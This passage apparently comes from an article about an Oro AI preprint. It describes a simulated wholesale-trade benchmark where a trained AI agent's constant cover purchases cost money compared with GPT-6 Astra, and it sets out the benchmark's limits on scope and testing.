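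Emergency purchases then used up the cash needed for cover. In five of the 12 quarters, the agent at some point couldn't pay for cover, and customers received short deliveries again. In normal quarters, where short deliveries have no lasting effect, constant cover was an unnecessary expense. The trained model lost \$3,557 on average in those quarters, while GPT-6 Astra made \$5,218. The researchers checked the missed offers one purchase at a time and didn't rerun whole quarters with different orders, so it is uncertain how much profit better planning would have added.

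### One simulated trade

The paper is a preprint from Oro AI, the company that built the benchmark. The simulator covers only one trade. The researchers included a delayed effect only if ignoring it cost a buyer at least 0.25% of normal revenue in at least four of the six stores. They rejected four other effects, including a fall in outside demand and a decline in supplier quality. The results therefore show how models handle serious delayed effects, not how often real businesses face them.

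The final test also used only one business, and its customers reacted to short deliveries by the same rules as customers in the training businesses. A harder test would change those rules after training, for example by having restaurants leave after a single bad delivery or forgive shortages when the wholesaler warns them in advance.
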